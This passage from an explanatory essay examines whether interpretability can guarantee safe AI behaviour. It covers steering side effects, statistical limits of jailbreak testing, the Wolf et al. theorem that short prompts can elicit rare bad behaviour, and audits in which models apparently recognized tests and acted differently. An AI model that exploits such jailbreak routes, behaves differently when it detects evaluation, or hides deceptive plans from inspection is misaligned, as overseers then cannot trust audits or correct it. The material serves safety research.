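Sometimes there may be no place to intervene that changes one behaviour without affecting another. If French and Spanish use the same connections all the way to a shared token such as "le", preventing the model from writing that token will affect both. Other behaviours, such as giving shorter and longer answers, conflict by definition, so no method can produce both at once. But this doesn't fully explain the side effects Ong and colleagues measured. A single pattern, running roughly from brief answers to elaborate ones, accounted for about 64% of the variation under steering, while the strongest pattern in unsteered text accounted for only 9–10%. Answer length explained at most 19% of the side effects.

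Ong and colleagues also replaced their predicted change in the later activations with the change that steering actually caused. This hardly improved their forecasts of side effects, so most of the remaining error came from the probes, which captured only part of what the later activations meant. Better probes should make side effects easier to forecast, but they wouldn't by themselves make the side effects smaller. The experiment also doesn't show how many of the 22 to 33 side effects per behaviour a better-chosen vector could avoid.

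## Whether an interpretation can guarantee safe behaviour on every input

Side effects arise when an engineer changes a model. A jailbreak doesn't require any change to the model, because the attacker only chooses what to type. To call a model N *jailbreak-proof* is to claim that

$$N(x) \notin H \quad \text{for every } x \in X$$

where X contains every input that users may send, and H contains every output that the developers want to prevent. Models choose their words partly at random, so the strict version of this claim requires that no possible reply to x falls in H. A developer might settle for a tiny probability of a harmful reply, but it would still have to be tiny for every x.

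This claim already involves a contrast, because someone has to separate H from acceptable outputs that resemble it. Two companies could disagree about whether the same reply about a toxic compound is a jailbreak. Even if everyone agrees on H, researchers will have tested their interpretation of the model only on a set of inputs S that is much smaller than X.

### From 3,000 prompts to all of them

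A model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens has 100,000<sup>20</sup> = 10<sup>100</sup> possible prompts of 20 tokens, which is about the length of a short sentence. A computer that had tested a trillion prompts per second since the Big Bang would have covered about 4 × 10<sup>29</sup> of them. Most of the possible prompts are gibberish, but users may still send them.

Testers therefore take samples. If a fraction p of prompts cause a failure, the chance of seeing no failures in n random tests is (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. Setting this to 5% gives the highest failure rate that we can't rule out with 95% confidence:

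$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

After 3,000 tests without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 0.1%. A service that handles ten million similar prompts a day could still fail on 10,000 of them. Lowering the bound to one in a billion would take about three billion tests without a failure.

The bound also applies only to prompts from the distribution that the testers sampled. Suppose 10<sup>80</sup> of the 10<sup>100</sup> short prompts are jailbreaks. A random prompt has a 10<sup>−20</sup> chance of being one, so random testing will almost certainly never find any. But somebody who searches for jailbreaks, and learns from each failed attempt, could find one of the 10<sup>80</sup>. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025) that the only way to discover that a jailbreak exists is to find it empirically.

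An interpretation could help by giving a reason why the model refuses, so that nobody has to check every prompt. Suppose researchers find a unit for "harmful request". They could infer that the model is jailbreak-proof from two claims:

1. Every input that could otherwise lead to an output in H raises the unit above a threshold.
2. Whenever the unit is above that threshold, the model refuses.

Both claims are about every input. If each passes 3,000 random tests, each may still fail 0.1% of the time, so the model may fail about 0.2% of the time. Testing refusal directly on 3,000 cases would give a tighter bound. The interpretation becomes more useful if the researchers can prove one of the claims. For example, they might use the weights of the later layers to prove the second claim for every possible activation, and then they would need to test only the first.

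The first claim depends on the label being accurate. A unit that separates harmful requests from harmless ones in the researchers' data may respond to harmful requests in general or only to those in plain wording, and it would support the guarantee only if it responds to harmful requests in general. The second claim needs more than an accurate label, because steering towards harmless concepts can weaken refusals.

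### A guarantee that names no feature

Interpretations depend on contrasts, but this doesn't imply that they can't guarantee safety. A model's behaviour on every input can sometimes be proved without interpreting any of its features. For example, if an engineer sets the logit of one token to minus infinity at every step, she can prove that the model will never write that token, whatever the prompt. Gross and colleagues' brute-force proof for the four-number task also covered every input without any interpretation.

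A model that can't output a particular token can still discuss the topic by spelling the word with other tokens or using a synonym. A proof about jailbreaks would need a formal definition of H, which is hard to write for "instructions that would help someone make a poison". In 2024 David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues proposed "guaranteed safe AI", which combines a formal safety specification, a mathematical model of the world and a verifier that checks the AI system against both. Such a guarantee depends on the quality of the specification and the world model, but it doesn't require anyone to label the network's units.

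The argument from contrasts therefore also needs the premise that any interpretation short enough to use leaves out something that could affect the model's behaviour. Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) defend a version of this premise in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*. They note that an advanced model's weights take up terabytes, and they doubt that anyone could reduce its behaviour to a paragraph. They argue that compression loses the edge cases, and that risks often arise there.

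There is a good argument that no account of a model can be both short and complete, but a guarantee about one property may not need a complete account. For example, we can prove that a sorting program always puts its list in order while ignoring most of what the computer does. A guarantee based on an incomplete interpretation depends on whether we can limit the effect of whatever the interpretation leaves out.

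For example, suppose a later step leads to a refusal whenever w·h is positive, where w has length 1 and the activation h has length 20. An SAE gives a copy ĥ and leaves a remainder r that has a tenth of the squared length of h, so r has length 20√0.1, or about 6.3. If the copy gives a score of 2, then

$$w \cdot h = w \cdot \hat{h} + w \cdot r = 2 + w \cdot r$$

The remainder could put the score anywhere between −4.3 and 8.3. In 4,096 dimensions, a remainder in a random direction typically changes the score by only 0.1. The SAE would therefore predict this refusal correctly on nearly every ordinary prompt, but it doesn't rule out a prompt that produces a remainder pointing against w.

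Such a prompt may not exist, because users choose words and not activations. If someone proved that w·r is at least −2 for every prompt, the model would be guaranteed to refuse every prompt whose copy scores above 2, even if nobody could explain the remainder. An interpretation that leaves a remainder can therefore provide a guarantee, but only after somebody has bounded the remainder's effect and shown that the labels are right on every input.

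### A theorem about rare behaviour

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023) give a more direct reason to doubt that a model is jailbreak-proof. In *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, they prove that, under certain assumptions, if training makes a bad behaviour rare but does not eliminate it, some prompt will bring it out.

They treat a language model as a probability distribution P over text and write it as a mixture of a badly behaved part and a well-behaved part:

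$$P = \alpha P_- + (1-\alpha)P_+$$

A scoring function rates the behaviour in each sentence from −1 (very bad) to 1 (very good). The theorem assumes that:

- α is greater than zero, so the bad part has some weight.
- After any prompt, the bad part's average score is at most γ, a negative number.
- After any number of sentences from the bad part, its next sentence provides on average more than β units of evidence that it came from the bad part rather than the good one.

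Evidence here is the weight of evidence, with natural logarithms instead of base-2 ones. Given these assumptions, for any ε > 0 there is a prompt that brings the whole model's average score below γ + ε, and a prompt of this many sentences is enough:

$$n = \frac{1}{\beta}\left(\ln\frac{1}{\alpha} + \ln\frac{1}{\varepsilon} + \ln 4\right)$$

The proof works because a prompt changes the weights of the mixture. Each sentence typical of the bad part multiplies the odds of the bad part against the good one by about e<sup>β</sup>. After n such sentences, odds that began near α grow to about αe<sup>βn</sup>, and the model's continuation resembles text from the bad part.

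Since α appears inside a logarithm, making the behaviour much rarer lengthens the prompt only slightly. If α is one in a billion, β is 10 and ε is 0.1, then n is 2.4, so three sentences are enough. Making the bad part another million times rarer adds 1.4 sentences.

Wolf and colleagues extended the theorem to some common defences. If the developer starts every conversation with instructions to behave well, the sufficient length grows in proportion to the length of those instructions. The model's own good replies also make a conversation harder to steer towards bad behaviour. Generating k replies and showing the user only the best adds ln k/β sentences to the sufficient length, or 0.7 sentences for a thousand replies when β is 10. All but the last of these extensions need stronger assumptions than the original theorem.

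They also estimated these quantities for Llama models, and found values of 18 to 30 for ln(1/α) and 5 to 20 for β. Nobody knows how to extract the two parts from a real model, so they used separately trained models as stand-ins. In one experiment, the chat version of Llama 2 13B lost its good behaviour after about three sentences, roughly as their estimates predicted.

For two behaviours, β was about five times larger after safety training than before. Wolf and colleagues conjecture that safety training makes bad behaviour rarer but also easier to distinguish from good behaviour. If training raised ln(1/α) from 6 to 20 and β from 2 to 10, the bad part would be about a million times rarer, but the leading term of n would fall from 3 sentences to 2.

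The mixture assumption is easy to accept because we can split any distribution into two parts. The other assumptions are more demanding. The bad part has to stay bad whatever the user writes, and it has to remain distinguishable from the good part as the text gets longer, although Wolf and colleagues show that the second requirement can be relaxed somewhat. A model might have a rare bad behaviour that doesn't belong to any part with these properties.

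The theorem also doesn't apply if training removes the behaviour entirely, and it describes a model with fixed weights and no separate filter to block bad outputs. Wolf and colleagues suggest that limits on prompt length might in theory protect a model. But n is a sufficient length for a jailbreak, and a shorter prompt might also work, so a limit below n would not prove the model safe.

Wolf and colleagues recommend research on methods that control a model while it runs, such as steering. In 2024 Wolf and several of the same colleagues found that good behaviour increases roughly in proportion to the strength of steering, while the loss of helpfulness grows with the square of that strength, so a small amount of steering may be worth the lost helpfulness. These results describe averages, so they don't rule out a failure on a particular prompt.

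### How much people expect from interpretability

Amodei hoped in 2025 that looking inside models might let developers "systematically block all jailbreaks". His more concrete goals were weaker, and a method could meet all of them and still miss a jailbreak. He wanted a "brain scan" with a high probability of finding a wide range of problems, and expected interpretability to reach that point within five to ten years. He said Anthropic's target for 2027 was to reliably detect "most model problems".

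He also thought that even a small model might contain a billion or more concepts. If so, Anthropic's list of over 30 million features for Claude 3 Sonnet covered at most about 3% of them.

*Safety Cases* describes an even more ambitious goal, an "understanding safety case", in which researchers analyse a finished model well enough to certify that it produces only safe outputs. It says progress in interpretability "could eventually enable" this. The certification would have to cover every input, so it would need something like the proofs above, or an argument that the remainder can't make an output unsafe.

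Finding every feature might not be enough to guarantee safe behaviour. *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* criticizes "enumerative safety", the idea of listing all of a model's features and checking for dangerous ones. A feature that responds to guns may help a model recognize a dangerous weapon or plan to use one, and we can't tell which from the feature alone. Dangerous abilities such as hacking also come from combinations of many features. Thirty million features form about 450 trillion pairs, not counting larger groups.

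The essay also quotes the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger, who argues that a deceptive model may have no plan to deceive until it meets an opportunity, just as a factory cleaning robot has no plan for what to do in a jungle. If he is right, examining the model's activations before then won't reveal what it would do when the opportunity arises. To work that out from the weights, researchers would have to know which situation to ask about, or have a method that covers every situation.

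In May 2025 Neel Nanda, who led Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, argued that interpretability would not reliably find deceptive AI but was still worth having as one layer of defence among several. An unreliable check can be valuable if it finds some problems that the other checks miss. Suppose behavioural tests miss 20% of dangerous models and an interpretability check misses 50%. If their mistakes are independent, the two together miss 10%. If the interpretability check misses everything that the behavioural tests miss, the two together still miss 20%.

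Hendrycks and Hiscott are less optimistic, mainly because of the field's record. They point out that SAEs did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent in users' messages, and that Google DeepMind then gave SAE research a lower priority. They prefer *representation engineering*, which studies and alters patterns across many neurons without first working out the mechanism. That may be a better way to make models safer, but it doesn't guarantee safe behaviour on every input, because someone still has to choose the patterns and the inputs on which to test them.

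The claim that the returns have been "roughly nonexistent" seems too strong, given results such as the removal of gender from the profession classifiers. To be useful as a layer of defence, interpretability only has to find some problems that other methods miss, and some evidence from developers' own audits in 2026 is relevant to whether it does.

### What developers claimed in 2026

In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, for example, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) used two language models to read the activations of Claude Opus 4.6 during an audit before its release. One model turns an activation into a written description, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from that description. Training rewards the pair for accurate rebuilding but doesn't directly reward true descriptions.

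The descriptions revealed cases where Claude apparently believed it was being tested but didn't say so, which a transcript alone might not have shown. The team checked these cases with independent methods, including other interpretability techniques and changes to the prompt. But such findings are better at showing that something is present than that it is absent, because a model may sometimes recognize a test even if a thousand readings show no sign of it.

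A model that recognizes a behavioural test may behave differently during the test than it does with users. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* says the company can't test a model in every possible environment and has to use more limited evaluations. Interpretability can help estimate how far the results will generalize, even if it doesn't show what the model will do on untested inputs.

Anthropic has tried to measure how often a model's awareness of being tested affects its choices. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes the procedure. An investigator with interpretability tools reviews each transcript from an automated audit, and a judge scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the internal readings connect awareness of a test to a concrete choice by the model. The share of transcripts scoring 6 or more was 32% for Claude Opus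 5, 35% for Mythos 5.1, 36% for Opus 5.5 and 43% for Mythos 5.2.

Cheema objects that Anthropic's wording leaves the real prevalence of awareness unclear, and that the company says little about how awareness changes the behaviour of Mythos 5.2, or in which direction. Both points affect how much weight to give a clean audit. If an audit of 3,000 random transcripts finds no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 0.1%. Discarding the 43% in which awareness may have influenced the model leaves 1,710 transcripts and raises the bound to about 0.18%, and even this assumes that the remaining transcripts represent ordinary use.

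Anthropic's public claims about safety are also limited. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low and states that the company has "not found evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak", but it doesn't claim that no such jailbreak exists. Anthropic also chose a temporarily wider safety margin against jailbreaks, which would be unnecessary if it could guarantee safe behaviour. *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) reports the company's best results so far on a behavioural audit with thousands of simulated scenarios, but adds that its alignment testing still has limits.

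New evidence can change such judgements. Three weeks earlier, Anthropic had raised its estimate of catastrophic misalignment risk from "very low" to "low" in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. It attributed the change to greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity evaluations.

OpenAI has organized its approach around *safety cases*. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) define these in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. "Acceptably" allows some risk, and "in a given context" limits the scope, so a safety case can be sound without guaranteeing safe behaviour on every input.

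OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and says it will be hard to make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that OpenAI's guidelines cover alignment training, containment and monitoring, and apply only to reinforcement learning, not to deployment.

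Interpretability has a supporting role in this work. *How we measure alignment* describes three approaches: fixed evaluations, observation of real use, and AI agents that search for misbehaviour. OpenAI plans to make the last of these a core source of evidence for its safety cases. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*, the company also monitors models with classifiers that run on their activations. If staff can't confirm within 30 minutes that an alert is false, OpenAI stops the process that caused it. Such a classifier can be useful even if it predicts misbehaviour without identifying the cause.

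In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the newsletter writer thezvi reports that OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors in November 2026. One, Goodfire, will analyse models' internals during training. Another, Apollo Research, will examine four claims, including that strong evaluations and attempts to provoke misbehaviour don't lead models to subvert their developers' intentions. This claim is about the results of particular tests, so assessors can check it without proving anything about every input.

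OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) explains that the company can't yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm during research, so it also depends heavily on security and on isolating models from the internet. This is close to Nanda's position that interpretability is one of several layers, each of which can fail.

### Writing a limited claim

An interpretation can support one of these layers if its claim is precise enough to check. Suppose researchers want to use a unit labelled "request for poison instructions" as an alarm. They should declare at least four things:

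| Part of the claim | What they might declare |
|---|---|
| Contrast | Requests for instructions to make a poison, rather than questions about how to treat poisoning |
| Inputs | Single messages in English, up to 200 tokens long, drawn at random from two named collections |
| Interventions | Replacing the unit's value with its average on the treatment questions, with no other change |
| Remainder | A tenth of the squared length of the activations is unexplained, and nobody has traced how later layers use the unit |

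They also need to report a measure and its results. Suppose the unit rises above the alarm threshold on all 3,000 poison requests and on 12 of 3,000 treatment questions. They can then claim, with 95% confidence, that the alarm misses less than about 0.1% of poison requests from the first collection. The observed false-alarm rate on treatment questions is 0.4%.

Suppose the replacement also reduces the model's refusal rate on poison requests from 99% to 40%. The unit then affects refusal under that intervention, but something else can also cause refusals, since the model still refuses 40% of the requests without the unit's usual signal.

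A developer could use these results to justify adding the alarm to a service with similar English messages. The results wouldn't justify removing the other safeguards, or promising that the alarm will work against people trying to avoid it. If the unit is later found not to activate on the same requests in Welsh, the original claim will still be true, because it covered only English. But a developer with Welsh-speaking users will need another test, and perhaps another alarm.
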